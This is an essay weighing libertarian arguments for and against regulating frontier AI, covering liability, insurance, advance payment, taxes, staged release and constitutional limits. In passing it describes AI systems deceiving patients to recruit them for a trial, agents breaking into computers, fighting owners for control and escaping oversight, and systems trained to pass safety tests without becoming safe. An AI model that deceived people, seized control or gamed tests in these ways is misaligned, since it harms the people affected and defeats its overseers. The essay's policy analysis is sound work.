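*The Implications of Libertarianism for Compulsory Vaccination* (Bernstein 2017) raises two objections. One is that the test of acceptable risk tacitly relies on welfare. It permits driving because driving makes people better off, whereas libertarians deny that the state may restrict liberty to make people better off. Brennan has a partial answer, because the test requires an advantage to each exposed person rather than the largest total, which makes it more like a trade than a sacrifice. Nozick discussed a similar idea from Charles Fried, in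 which people accept normal risks from others in return for the freedom to impose them. But nobody has agreed to this trade, and libertarians usually refuse to treat a hypothetical agreement as a real one. Bernstein's objection therefore holds against strict libertarians, though it is weaker against those who already allow driving because the benefits are mutual.

The other objection is that the clean hands principle would justify far too much. Millions of inefficient cars together do a great deal of damage to the environment, though each does almost none. If the state may forbid negligible contributions to a collective risk, it may ban these cars, and libertarians strongly oppose such interference with markets. A libertarian could reply that polluters should pay for their pollution. But most people contribute slightly to some collective risk almost every hour, and the principle gives officials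 a reason to interfere with every activity that does so.

In *Libertarianism and Collective Action* (2018), Charlie Blunden objects to the marksmen story because each marksman's bullet would be enough to kill the child. A libertarian can therefore condemn the eleventh shot under a simpler rule: nobody may do something sufficient to cause harm. This individual sufficiency principle doesn't cover vaccine refusal, because one unvaccinated person in a well-protected town endangers almost nobody else.

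Blunden then offers a closer comparison, in which many programmers, acting separately and meaning no harm, each send a small piece of code to somebody's website. Each piece is harmless on its own, but the site may crash once the number of pieces reaches a threshold. If it is wrong to send the piece that reaches the threshold, something like the clean hands principle must explain why. But then the principle applies only near the threshold, and the state should stop using force once the danger has passed. For vaccines, the threshold is the level needed for herd immunity.

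It matters whether the state may act before a threshold is crossed or only afterwards. The paper at one point describes a threshold that society is approaching, while *Getting libertarians on board with mandatory vaccination* (Blunden 2018) says libertarians should support compulsion once vaccination has fallen below it. For measles the difference is small, because a country that acts a little late has an outbreak and then recovers. For AI the difference could be decisive, because a law that applies only after the threshold is useless if the threshold is the point at which people can no longer control the systems.

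### Is one developer's risk large enough by itself?

Because a few companies do most of the dangerous work, the argument about AI may not need the clean hands principle. Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and about 240 million people have a licence to drive, which is about one death for every 6,000 drivers. If a single AI company adds a one in a million chance of killing everyone, that means 8,000 expected deaths, as many as 48 million drivers cause in a year. A company would impose this much risk if it were responsible for one part in 4,000 of the 0.4% chance of extinction that superforecasters gave in 2022.

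A strict individualist would reply that rights belong to individuals, so the law should not add up small risks across eight billion people, as a utilitarian would. If a company has a one in a million chance of causing extinction, each person faces at most a one in a million chance of death, which is about the risk of dying on a 200-mile car journey, so on this view the company wrongs nobody very much.

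The answer fails if the risk is higher. At 1 in 10,000, every person alive faces the same risk as someone living beside Brennan's bomb, and libertarians who would remove the bomb can use the same principle to stop the company. At 1 in 1,000, the company's conduct is like holding a thousand-chamber revolver to each person's head. So the case against a single developer can rest on ordinary individual rights if its own contribution to the danger is somewhere above 1 in 10,000. Below that, the case increasingly depends on adding up small risks to many people, which some libertarians will not do.

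AI also meets the test of acceptable risk less easily than driving does. Drivers endanger one another on roughly equal terms, whereas a handful of companies endanger eight billion people who cannot impose a similar risk in return. Even if everyone gains from new medicines, as a developer could reply, they would not gain equally. A 70-year-old with cancer might sensibly accept a 1% risk of death for a good chance of a cure next year, while a healthy child has much more to lose and can wait. If a risk is acceptable only when it is to the advantage of each person exposed, the child's case is enough to make this one unacceptable, however many patients would benefit.

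Companies often say that a rival would build the same system anyway. The marksmen example is a good reply, since the child's certain death does not excuse the eleventh shot. But the comparison is unfair to a company that makes the outcome less dangerous by getting there first. Such a company is more like a man who takes a marksman's place and aims to miss. Whether he deserves praise depends on whether he will miss, and outsiders have little evidence of that besides his word.

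The clean hands principle is still relevant to people further from the danger, such as a chip maker, an investor or an academic who publishes a slightly better training method. None of them could cause a catastrophe alone. A libertarian who rejects the principle will want the law to exempt these people and apply only to companies whose own work is dangerous enough. Such a law would still cover some companies, though it would be narrower than many supporters of regulation want.

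### Self-defence against people who mean no harm

Libertarians allow people to defend themselves before they are harmed. If someone swings a fist at you, you may grab his arm, and if you discover that he has bought poison and noted when you eat, you may stop him before he uses it. AI developers are not trying to kill anyone, so they are more like a man who builds a nuclear reactor in his garage because he loves physics. He trusts his own skill and minds the risk less than his neighbours do. The neighbours may still stop him if a reasonable person who knew the facts would expect the reactor to contaminate the street, because his good intentions don't protect them from radiation.

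Nozick gave a formula for how much harm a defender may do:

permissible defensive harm = *f*(*H*) + *r* × *H*

*H* is the harm the defender is trying to prevent, and *r* is the attacker's responsibility for it, from 0 (not responsible) to 1 (fully responsible). *f*(*H*) is at least as large as *H*. Even if *r* is 0, as it would be for an insane attacker, the victim may defend himself with force up to *f*(*H*), but he must use a simpler measure if one would work.

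Nozick had attacks in mind rather than remote risks, but the formula is a useful check on the self-defence argument if *H* stands for expected harm. The project discussed earlier would earn its owner $10 billion and might do $1 trillion of damage. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 50, the expected harm is $20 billion, and the public may stop the project. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $0.1 billion, and self-defence could hardly justify costing the owner $10 billion to prevent it. Requiring a $10 million test would still be well within the limit.

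The argument is weakest where it relies on what a reasonable person would believe. Most people would agree that a reactor in a garage is dangerous, but informed people's estimates of the risk from AI range from well below 1% to well above 10%. Self-defence requires more than sincere fear, since otherwise anyone who feared his neighbour could attack him. Self-defence also doesn't justify individuals attacking a laboratory, because force has to be necessary, and it isn't while courts, legislatures and persuasion remain open. People set up governments partly to avoid being judges in their own cases.

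Self-defence supports inspection more strongly than it supports a ban. If the man with the reactor refuses to let anyone see it, his neighbours cannot tell whether it is safe, and his refusal makes their suspicion more reasonable. He may have good reasons for some secrecy, such as fear of thieves, but he can still let in an inspector whom both sides trust. AI companies are in a similar position when they withhold evidence about their models because it could help competitors.

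### How much discretion would officials have?

Expected harm can't be seen the way a broken window can, so when the state punishes it, somebody has to estimate it, and whoever makes the estimate has power over everyone else. Many libertarians think this power is the best reason to reject preventive laws. A government that wants to forbid something can always claim that it harms others, and rulers have banned books, religions and sexual practices because of the disasters these would supposedly bring. Rothbard warned that if the state may act on vague threats, "all manner of tyranny becomes excusable".

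Flanigan (2015), a libertarian philosopher who has compared refusing a vaccine to firing a gun into the air, answers a version of this objection in a blog post on compulsory vaccination. Flanigan thinks the objection confuses whether anyone may rightly stop a person from endangering others with whether officials will abuse the power to do it. Even someone who deeply distrusts the police can think it permissible to stop an assault.

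The distinction is correct, but it doesn't remove the problem. Actual officials will enforce a law on AI, and they may do harm with a power that perfect officials would use safely. For vaccines the danger is limited, because epidemiologists can calculate how many people need immunity and anyone can check the arithmetic. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for AI, so an official who decides whether a model is too dangerous to train will rely partly on judgement, and could favour a friend's company or punish a critic's.

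Laws can reduce this discretion without giving up prevention. Drink-driving laws punish people who have hit nobody, but most countries set a blood alcohol limit, so a conviction need not depend on whether an officer disliked the driver. Courts can also distinguish disagreements about how much a harm matters from claims without evidence, such as a prophecy that a play will cause an earthquake. The discretion objection is therefore a good reason to tie an AI law to measurable things. It is much stronger against a general power to stop anything officials consider risky, and supporters of regulation should not ask for that power.

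### When AIs harm people without violating their rights

Some people fear that AI systems could leave people destitute without ever attacking anyone. The systems would gradually become better than people at every job and earn more and more of the world's income. Then they, or the companies that run them, would outbid people for land, energy and materials. Suppose a farmer pays $200 an acre to rent a field and an AI business offers $2,000. The landowner and the business gain, but food becomes more expensive. If this happens everywhere, a person with no property and no saleable skill could starve even though nobody has robbed or cheated him.

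Libertarian rights do not forbid this. Each step is a voluntary sale, and losing customers to a better competitor does not violate a human worker's rights, just as it did not violate a canal company's rights when customers switched to the railways. Nozick did put one limit on property. Nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes, because taking it leaves others worse off than if it had remained unowned. But he explicitly excluded losses from ordinary competition. The limit might apply if AI businesses ended up with nearly all the land or water, though by then it could be difficult to enforce.

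A libertarian can point out that property owners would do well in such a world, since they could rent land to AIs at high prices or grow rich from shares in AI companies. But the poorer half of humanity owns only about 2% of the world's wealth, and even people who start with property might lose it when dealing with AIs that are far better at selling than people are at refusing. Libertarian law forbids fraud, so it could deal with AIs that lied, but it provides much less protection against an honest offer that is attractive now and ruinous in thirty years.

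The rights-based argument for regulating AI is therefore limited in the same way as the economic one. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not losses caused by changes in prices. Someone equally alarmed by a peaceful human decline would have to justify preventing it with a principle about welfare or about what people owe one another, because the non-aggression principle doesn't cover it. The state may have good reasons of that kind, but a strict libertarian will reject them.

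### Why some consequentialist libertarians want regulation

Consequentialist libertarians can avoid most of these puzzles. They usually oppose regulation because it raises costs, discourages research and slows economic growth, and because its side effects often outweigh its benefits. This objection assumes that technological progress is good. It nearly always is, which is why slow licensing does so much damage when it delays a useful medicine. But if a particular technology is likely to kill everyone within a decade or two, slowing it down is a benefit.

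A libertarian can have a low opinion of government and still want it to regulate AI, in the hope that regulation will slow development, as it usually does, and give researchers time to learn how to control the systems. They need not believe that officials will understand the models, that compulsory tests will catch a dangerous one, or that a law will achieve its stated aim.

This changes which objections are relevant. A critic has to show that regulation would leave less time, waste the time it gained, or put AI in the hands of a government that used it to oppress people. Any of these could make a law worse than no law, even for someone who is terrified of AI. It is not enough to say that governments ruin whatever they touch, because the most familiar way they do so is by causing delay, and delaying AI would gain time.

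The argument also depends heavily on how likely the disaster is. A libertarian who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone can easily choose to support regulation. One who puts the risk at 0.4% has to weigh it against delayed medicines and powers that officials may never give back, and could reasonably accept a light law but oppose a strict one. This may explain why libertarians who campaign for AI regulation often seem more pessimistic than other campaigners. People who dislike regulation will ask for it only if they are very worried, so less worried libertarians don't join the campaign. The campaigners' pessimism is therefore not evidence that libertarians in general expect disaster, or that disaster is more likely.

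## Could AI developers pay for the risks they impose instead of being forbidden to take them?

A libertarian who accepts that AI developers endanger other people may still want the state to charge developers for the risks they impose instead of forbidding them. A charge lets the company decide whether to take a risk, and the company knows its own systems better than any official. But the charge has to depend on how large the risk is, and someone has to be able to collect it.

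### Suing after the harm

Lawsuits are the most familiar way to make companies pay for harm. In September 2026, when the heads of the AI companies called for a slowdown, Trump's adviser David Sacks told them to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", according to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. On this view, companies that have to pay for the harm they cause shouldn't need an official's approval first.

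American law is less demanding than this implies. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, points out that victims usually have to prove negligence, which courts define narrowly. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the driver needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the risk. A court would likewise ask whether an AI company ran the usual tests, not whether it should have built the model. Since nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, a company could take every normal precaution, still cause a disaster, and owe the victims nothing.

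Weil would rather apply strict liability, a duty to pay for harm one causes even if one took reasonable care. People who use dynamite or keep tigers already have this duty. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a Rhode Island bill that would extend it to some harms caused by AI agents. Suppose someone tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and it steals strangers' identities and hides what it is doing. The user could not have foreseen this, and the victims may be unable to identify a precaution the developer failed to take. The bill would still make the developer pay if a person who did the same thing would be liable.

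Strict liability suits AI because people disagree about how dangerous it is, and legislators don't have to settle that question before they pass the law. If a developer is right that its models are harmless, it will never have to pay damages.

Some harms, however, are too large for anyone to pay for. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when weighing safety rules, a figure mentioned in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people. Those deaths would be valued at $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion. But a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay only $0.1 billion, or 1% of the expected harm. It would expect to pay the same amount if the accident killed ten million people.

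Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it might cause. Insurance does not help much, because the largest policies cover about $10 billion, or about 1,000 deaths, according to an interview with Weil. Companies also couldn't be made to pay for human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue them.

### Making small accidents pay for large ones

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. Courts can already award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss in order to deter bad conduct. Weil would have courts award them when a small accident reveals that a company had risked a much larger one.

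Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug company. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives some into taking part, and several suffer serious side effects. Nobody wanted the system to lie, and a more capable system with the same fault might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. The company would therefore pay for both the injuries and the disaster it had risked.

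In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each victim's share:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> ÷ C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> ÷ E<sub>A</sub>)

- *S* is the punitive damages that one victim receives.
- *N* is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to collect damages.
- *C<sub>P</sub>* is this victim's own loss, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total loss for which victims can collect.
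- *E<sub>P</sub>* measures how far precautions that protect this victim also reduce the risk of disaster. If halving the risk to the victim halves the risk of disaster too, it is 1. If it cuts the risk of disaster by only 10%, it is 0.2.
- *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average of that measure over all the harms for which victims can collect.

Suppose that releasing the trial system created a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, or 100 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, *N* is $1 billion. If the patients' injuries total $50 million, a patient with $1 million of injuries suffered 2% of the loss and receives 2% of *N*, or $20 million, in punitive damages. If protecting that patient would have done only half as much to prevent the disaster as protecting the average patient, the award falls to $10 million.

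Weil defines *C<sub>T</sub>* as the loss expected in advance, but suggests that a court could instead add up the harm the system actually did. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose there was only a 1 in 10 chance that the system would reveal its danger through a small accident. A company that pays $1 billion if this happens, and nothing otherwise, expects to pay only $0.1 billion for a risk whose expected cost to other people is $1 billion. For the company to bear the full expected cost, the court would have to award $10 billion.

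The rarer such warnings are, the larger each award has to be. Weil accepts that punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times as large as a company can insure if there are 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, but only ten times as large if there are ten. For a company that can insure $10 billion, the limit is a catastrophe that kills a million people in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

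Extinction is much harder to cover. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion. Even if a small accident were certain to happen first, a company that could pay $10 billion could cover no more than a 1 in 8 million chance of extinction. Weil's original paper assumed that companies might insure up to $1 trillion, which would raise the limit to 1 in 80,000. Weil's remedy can therefore make companies careful about very small risks of extinction, but it can't make them account for the full cost of the much larger risks that worry people most.

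A company could also avoid the damages by eliminating the warning signs. For example, it might train a system not to deceive patients in ways they would notice, without fixing the underlying fault. Weil concedes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and wants the formula to give great weight to the *E* terms for that reason. But these terms only adjust awards in cases that reach court, so they have no effect if the company prevents a case from arising.

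The proposal would also need a change in the law. Weil told AXRP that American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and that the Constitution limits their size relative to the victim's loss. Juries would have to quantify the risk of a disaster that never happened, based on testimony from experts who disagree. Writing for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil calls this a "formidable epistemic challenge" but says that other ways of governing AI face it too. Weil also argues that juries can be wildly inaccurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because companies respond to the average award they expect. That argument is fair for a large industry with many lawsuits, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and one mistaken verdict could bankrupt any of them.

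### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson wanted to give juries less discretion. "Foom" is a nickname for the scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes control before its owners notice and then kills everyone. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson, who is less worried about this than many, observes that a long list of things would have to go wrong together. Accidents in which only some of them go wrong should therefore be much more common, and the law can charge more for those that come closer to the full scenario:

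D = (M + H) × F<sup>n</sup>

*D* is what the company owes and *H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is a fixed sum above zero, so that even a harmless-looking incident costs something, and *F* is a multiplier above 1. *n* is the number of warning signs, out of eight, that contributed to the harm:

1. the system was improving itself
2. it acted as an agent
3. it could do a wide range of tasks
4. it deceived people on purpose
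5. its owner monitored it negligently
6. its values had changed greatly
7. it fought its owner for control of itself
8. it stole other people's property

Suppose that *M* and *H* are both $1 million and *F* is 4. An accident with no warning signs costs the company $2 million. If an agent steals data from a stranger's server, two signs are present and the company owes $32 million. If all eight are present, it owes $131 billion. With an *F* of 2, the same eight signs would cost it only $512 million. The amount therefore depends heavily on *F*, which Hanson left for politicians to debate.

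In the AXRP interview, Weil objected that many of the signs are matters of degree. A system can be partly self-improving, and there's no obvious reason to count all eight signs equally. Weil's formula uses the right quantity, but nobody yet knows how to measure it. Hanson's formula is cruder but easier to apply, so a libertarian who worries about giving officials discretion has good reason to prefer it, provided the law defines each sign clearly.

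Some people who fear such a takeover reject Hanson's assumption about near misses. They think a system clever enough to take over would be clever enough to avoid a failed attempt first. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are some evidence against this view, because people found traces those agents left, though a much more capable agent might not leave such traces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known of these pessimists, nevertheless said that Hanson's scheme might help if countries enforced it worldwide.

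### Compulsory insurance and cover from the state

Hanson and Weil would both make developers buy insurance, as many countries require of drivers. Weil suggests that a regulator could decide how much cover a system needs, and the developer could release the system as soon as it bought that cover. Compulsory insurance would help with developers who don't believe in the danger. Weil mentions Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who dismisses fears of extinction and so would hardly be deterred by the threat of having to pay damages. An insurer would want to examine the system before covering it, because its own money would be at stake.

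*Foom Liability*, a response to Hanson's piece of the same title, recommends that the most ambitious AI companies insure themselves against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author at first thought this would amount to a near-total ban, but came to think it better than a pause because insurers would have a financial reason to study the risks carefully.

However, an insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy's limit. One that has sold $10 billion of cover loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $10 trillion. It would pay no claims after human extinction, so it could sell cover for that very cheaply.

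Insurers may also refuse to cover AI at any price. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) note in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from their corporate policies. If nobody will sell a policy, compulsory insurance amounts to a ban. A libertarian might still prefer this to a ban by officials, because insurers lose business to competitors if they are too cautious, while officials usually lose nothing.

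Governments have dealt with uninsurable risks before. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes it easier for victims of an American nuclear accident to claim compensation, but caps what the plant's owners have to pay. A similar law could commit the state to cover losses above some limit after an AI disaster, so victims would receive more than a bankrupt company could give them.

But the state would also be subsidising the risk. If the law capped the developer's liability at $10 billion for the system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the developer would expect to pay $10 million and the public would bear the other $9.99 billion of expected damage. Weil argues that a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent disasters. A cap can work for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe and can require it directly, whereas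 nobody can write such rules for frontier AI.

The state could avoid the subsidy by charging each developer a premium, really a tax, that matched its risk, including the risk of disasters after which nobody could claim compensation.

### Paying everyone in advance

Nobody could collect compensation after an extinction, but developers could pay beforehand. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares calls this "apocalypse insurance", although, as critics have said, a payment in advance isn't really insurance. Developers would immediately pay everyone they put at risk. Soares regards gambling with other people's lives as a form of theft if the gambler can't cover the losses. Someone who lives under a flight path might fairly ask the airline for a tiny sum for the risk, and on the same principle everyone could ask an AI company for a much larger one.

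This is Nozick's idea of compensating everyone exposed to a risk. One critic worked out roughly what it might cost, using the superforecasters' estimate, which was 0.38% before rounding:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Value the world at 20 times its annual output of about $100 trillion | $2,000 trillion |
| Multiply by a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 | $7.6 trillion |
| Divide into 77 equal yearly payments, from 2023 to 2100 | about $100 billion a year |

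AI companies might be able to afford this, given that one of them has told investors it could be worth more than $2 trillion. But the sum comes to only about $12 a year for each person alive, for a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 20,000. That values a life at $250,000. If a life were valued at the American figure of $10 million, the industry would owe nearly $4 trillion a year, or about $500 per person, and would probably have to shut down.

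The critic thought even the lower price led to strange results. Anyone whose work had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year, and it is hard to see how anyone could show whether a university laboratory's risk was above or below that level.

Soares would let companies pay partly with a share of the wealth their systems might create, which opens a loophole. A company that planned to keep 10% of everything a superintelligence produced could promise to keep only 9% and give the rest of humanity the difference. That promise might be valued at far more than $100 billion a year, but the company would have paid nothing and would be just as dangerous as before. Without some arrangement like this, though, the scheme might price out a project with a 0.38% chance of disaster and a 99% chance of making everyone rich and healthy.

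Another objection is that some people would refuse at any price. A poor person might accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, while someone who already had $50 million might turn down any sum, because they could already buy almost everything they wanted. To keep one refusal from blocking a project, officials would have to set a price that everyone must accept. The trade would then no longer be voluntary, and libertarians liked the scheme mainly because it was. The objection is weak for a one-in-a-million risk, which most people accept for much less than a fortune, but strong for a risk of several per cent.

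Soares agreed that the scheme was underspecified and did not expect any government to adopt it. Its aim was to show that a believer in free markets has no reason to let developers take such risks without paying. In practice, Soares wants states to enforce a worldwide halt because no existing institution could collect the payments.

### Taxing the danger

Governments already know how to collect taxes, and they don't need the consent of eight billion people to impose one. But hardly any of the AI taxes politicians have suggested would charge for catastrophic risk. Faivre and Cen list several, including Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to take a one-time payment in shares from large AI companies for a public fund, and Virginia's tax on the electricity that data centres use. A tax on unusually large profits would raise money from the companies that take the greatest risks, but a reckless company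 and a careful one with the same profit would pay the same amount, so the tax would give neither a reason to become more careful.

Weil, who used to campaign for a carbon tax, explained to AXRP why AI is harder to tax. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm, but one AI model may be much more dangerous than another of the same size. Faivre and Cen add that a tax on models above a certain size would encourage companies to build models just below that size. They suggest lower taxes for systems that pass safety tests, but a company might then learn to pass the tests without making its systems safer.

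A more modest case for taxing AI companies doesn't depend on knowing the expected harm. American tobacco companies pay fees that help fund the agency regulating them, and AI companies could fund the inspectors who oversee them in the same way. The money could also support safety research, which each developer has too little reason to fund itself because every other developer can use the results.

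### When developers and regulators disagree

Another difficulty, even for a government with a good estimate of the danger, is that developers may sincerely believe their systems are safer than the regulator thinks. Guerreiro and colleagues analyse this problem with an economic model. Suppose a new system is worth $10 billion to its developer and users together, but would do $60 billion of harm to others if it proved dangerous.

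| | Regulator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the system is dangerous | 50% | 5% |
| Expected harm | $30 billion | $3 billion |
| Benefit minus expected harm | −$20 billion | +$7 billion |
| Expected gain from a test that would settle the question | $5 billion | $9.5 billion |

If the law makes the developer pay for harm afterwards, the developer expects to pay $3 billion and releases the system, even though the regulator thinks it should not. This happens even if the developer could pay the full $60 billion. A $30 billion tax in advance solves that part of the problem, because the developer will no longer release the system immediately.

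It might still be worth testing the system on a small group of users. A larger group makes the test more likely to reveal a danger but exposes more people to it. The developer is almost certain that the result will be good and that a profitable release will follow, so it values the test at $9.5 billion, nearly twice the regulator's estimate, and will choose too large a group. The regulator could correct this with a higher tax on testing, but the right rate depends on how optimistic the developer is, which only the developer knows. If asked, the developer has a reason to understate its optimism, because less optimistic developers pay less. A single rate for all developers will be too low for some and too high for others.

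Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a rule with two stages:

1. If the expected harm is small compared with the benefit, the developer may release the system to everyone. If it is large, the developer may release it only to a limited number of users, which the regulator sets.
2. Once the results are in, the regulator either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

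The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. The rule doesn't rely on damages, so it also works if the developer could never pay for the harm. British financial regulators have let firms try out new products on limited numbers of customers since 2015, and more than 50 regulators now do something similar. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks, though no law required it to.

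In the model, a tax works as well as a rule once the test is done. The government charges nothing for a safe system and takes all the revenue from a harmful one, which has the same effect as allowing the first and banning the second. The tax's only flaw is that it leads to a test of the wrong size.

The model also uses the regulator's beliefs to evaluate every outcome. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule harms the public by delaying or blocking a useful product. Someone who trusts companies' judgement more than officials' has no reason to accept the result.

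More importantly, the harm in the model grows with the number of users. That fits AI-assisted fraud, but a system that escaped during training could do its damage before it had any users. In the model, if the developer can't withdraw a system after the test, the test can't guide a later decision, and the regulator has to allow or forbid the release on the evidence it already has. So the rule works best for harms that people can notice and stop.

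### Why another economist prefers liability

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, compares four ways to deal with a technology that has proved harmful when its rival may also be harmful. The paper finds that liability after the harm does at least as well as a tax, a tax does at least as well as a ban on using the technology, and a ban on research does worst.

A tax can work better than a ban because a harmful technology may become good enough to be worth the harm. Suppose a technology does $15 billion of damage and each improvement adds $10 billion to its value. After one improvement people should not use it, but after two it is worth $20 billion and they should. A ban on its use removes any reason to attempt the second improvement, whereas a tax equal to the damage lets people use the technology once it is worth more than the damage. Liability does better than a tax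 in Gans's comparison because the government taxes only harms it has already discovered, while liability also makes people consider harms that might still emerge.

Liability still has a role even when companies can't pay for all the damage, but Gans focuses on cases where the damage never exceeds the value of the improved technology. Gans agrees that the case for a ban becomes stronger when the damage is greater than that value. An AI catastrophe would plainly cause that much damage.

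Two other assumptions help explain why Gans and Guerreiro and colleagues disagree. In Gans's main model, everyone starts with the same estimate of the danger, so no developer underestimates the damages it will owe. Gans also reports that Guerreiro and colleagues favoured liability in the 2023 version of their paper, provided that companies could pay without limit. Gans's model also assumes that harm comes only from using a technology, never from research, and that people discover the harm by using it. (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who argue for gradual adoption, assume that people can learn while they wait.) The AI agents that broke into other people's computers during training and tests don't fit the assumption that research is harmless, so Gans's low ranking of research bans has little bearing on loss of control.

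### Where payment works and where it doesn't

Requiring developers to pay for harm can work when victims can trace the harm to a company that can afford to compensate them. More of AI's dangers meet these conditions than supporters of strict regulation sometimes admit.

| Harm | Can developers pay for it? |
|---|---|
| An agent breaks into one company's servers | Yes, under strict liability |
| A cyberattack does $5 billion of damage | Yes, if the developer has to carry insurance |
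| An AI-assisted attack kills a million people | Only in part, and only if smaller accidents usually come first |
| False information gradually spreads through a society | Hardly, because no particular victim can sue |
| People lose control of AI everywhere | No, unless the chance is minute |

For harms like the first two, a libertarian can reasonably reject licences and ask for strict liability with compulsory insurance instead. Existing negligence law is not enough, so even this scheme would usually need new legislation. It would also need agreements between countries, because a developer with no assets where its victims live can ignore their courts.

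Making developers pay for harm does less to discourage them from racing each other. If a company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and the rivals then rush out a dangerous system, the victims can sue only the rivals. Weil acknowledges this limit. He also acknowledges that if warnings are rare, governments may have to approve AI systems in advance, as they do with medicines.

For the largest harms, making AI developers pay for the risks they impose would in practice forbid them to take those risks. At $10 million a life, a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction costs other people $80 trillion, about four-fifths of everything the world produces in a year, and no developer could pay that.

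## Which AI rules respect property and civil rights?

If AI developers can't pay for the worst harm they might do, the law has to tell them in advance what they may do. Such a law also restricts people who have hurt nobody, such as researchers who want to publish, customers who rent computers, and companies whose models are harmless. Liberals and libertarians agree on much of what a government owes these people, and the US Constitution protects a good part of it. On their view, a rule should pass seven tests:

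1. Clear wording: people can tell beforehand what the law forbids.
2. Serious harm: the rule targets a grave danger to others, not bad taste or bad opinions.
3. Least intrusive means: no milder rule would work about as well.
4. Due process: the government gives reasons and evidence, and someone neutral hears the other side.
5. Free speech: people may publish, read and inquire.
6. No unreasonable search: officials can't look through papers and computers whenever they like.
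7. Compensation: the government pays for property it takes.

American courts enforce some property and civil rights much more strictly than others. They examine limits on speech closely but let legislatures restrict ordinary business for almost any plausible reason. An AI rule can therefore be lawful and still restrict a company more than a libertarian thinks the danger justifies.

### Clear wording and a fair hearing

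Until 1972, police in Jacksonville, Florida, could arrest people for being "rogues", "vagabonds" or "habitual loafers". The Supreme Court struck the ordinance down because nobody could know whether they were breaking it and the police could use it against anyone they disliked. Courts demand clearer wording when the penalty is prison than when it is a fine. The word "superintelligence" is therefore a problem for AI laws, because it has no settled meaning. A law can instead specify an exact number of deaths or amount of computing power.

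A fair hearing is valuable because tests make mistakes. Suppose officials test 1,000 models, 10 of which are dangerous. The test flags 9 of the 10, but it also flags 5% of the 990 safe models, or about 50. If officials block every flagged model, they block about 59, of which about 50 are safe. Holding them all back for a month may still be right if any of the nine dangerous models could kill thousands of people, but the owners of the safe models need a way to show that the test was wrong.

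In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago's health inspectors destroy food they judged rotten without first hearing the owner, who could sue later if the food had been good.

### Is a computer program speech?

In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a weapon, so Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish a program he had written. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that source code, the text that programmers write and read, was speech. It rejected the licensing scheme because officials had too much discretion and applicants had no guarantee of a prompt decision or a review in court. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court agreed in *Junger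 v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

That protection has limits. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against a hacker magazine that had posted a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech, but held that the government could restrict what it did when a computer ran it, as long as the restriction didn't burden speech much more than necessary.

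A frontier model is further from ordinary speech than either program. It consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read, and training it is largely an industrial process. But its answers are words, and free speech includes the right to read. A law against models that spread "misinformation" would restrict what models say and let officials decide which opinions people could ask a machine about. A law against releasing models that can break into hospital computers would instead restrict what models do. Courts have yet to settle how much protection AI models get, but a law limited to dangerous abilities deserves to survive a legal challenge and is much more likely to do so than one that restricts what models say.

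### Searches and confiscated property

Los Angeles used to require hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. The Supreme Court struck this down in 2015 because hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker before complying. The Court allows looser inspections in "closely regulated" industries, but said it had recognised only four: alcohol, guns, mines and car junkyards. Since AI is not one of them, a law that let inspectors enter a laboratory without a warrant would be hard to defend in court. Courts would be much more likely to uphold a law that let inspectors demand specific records, if the company could challenge the demand in court first.

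The Constitution also requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, which plainly covers seizing a data centre. A regulatory taking is harder to identify, because the owner keeps the property but a rule destroys much of its value. Courts usually consider how much the owner has lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a rule that makes land worthless generally requires compensation, unless long-standing law already forbade the use. The Court added that owners of movable property, which would include chips and models, should expect less protection.

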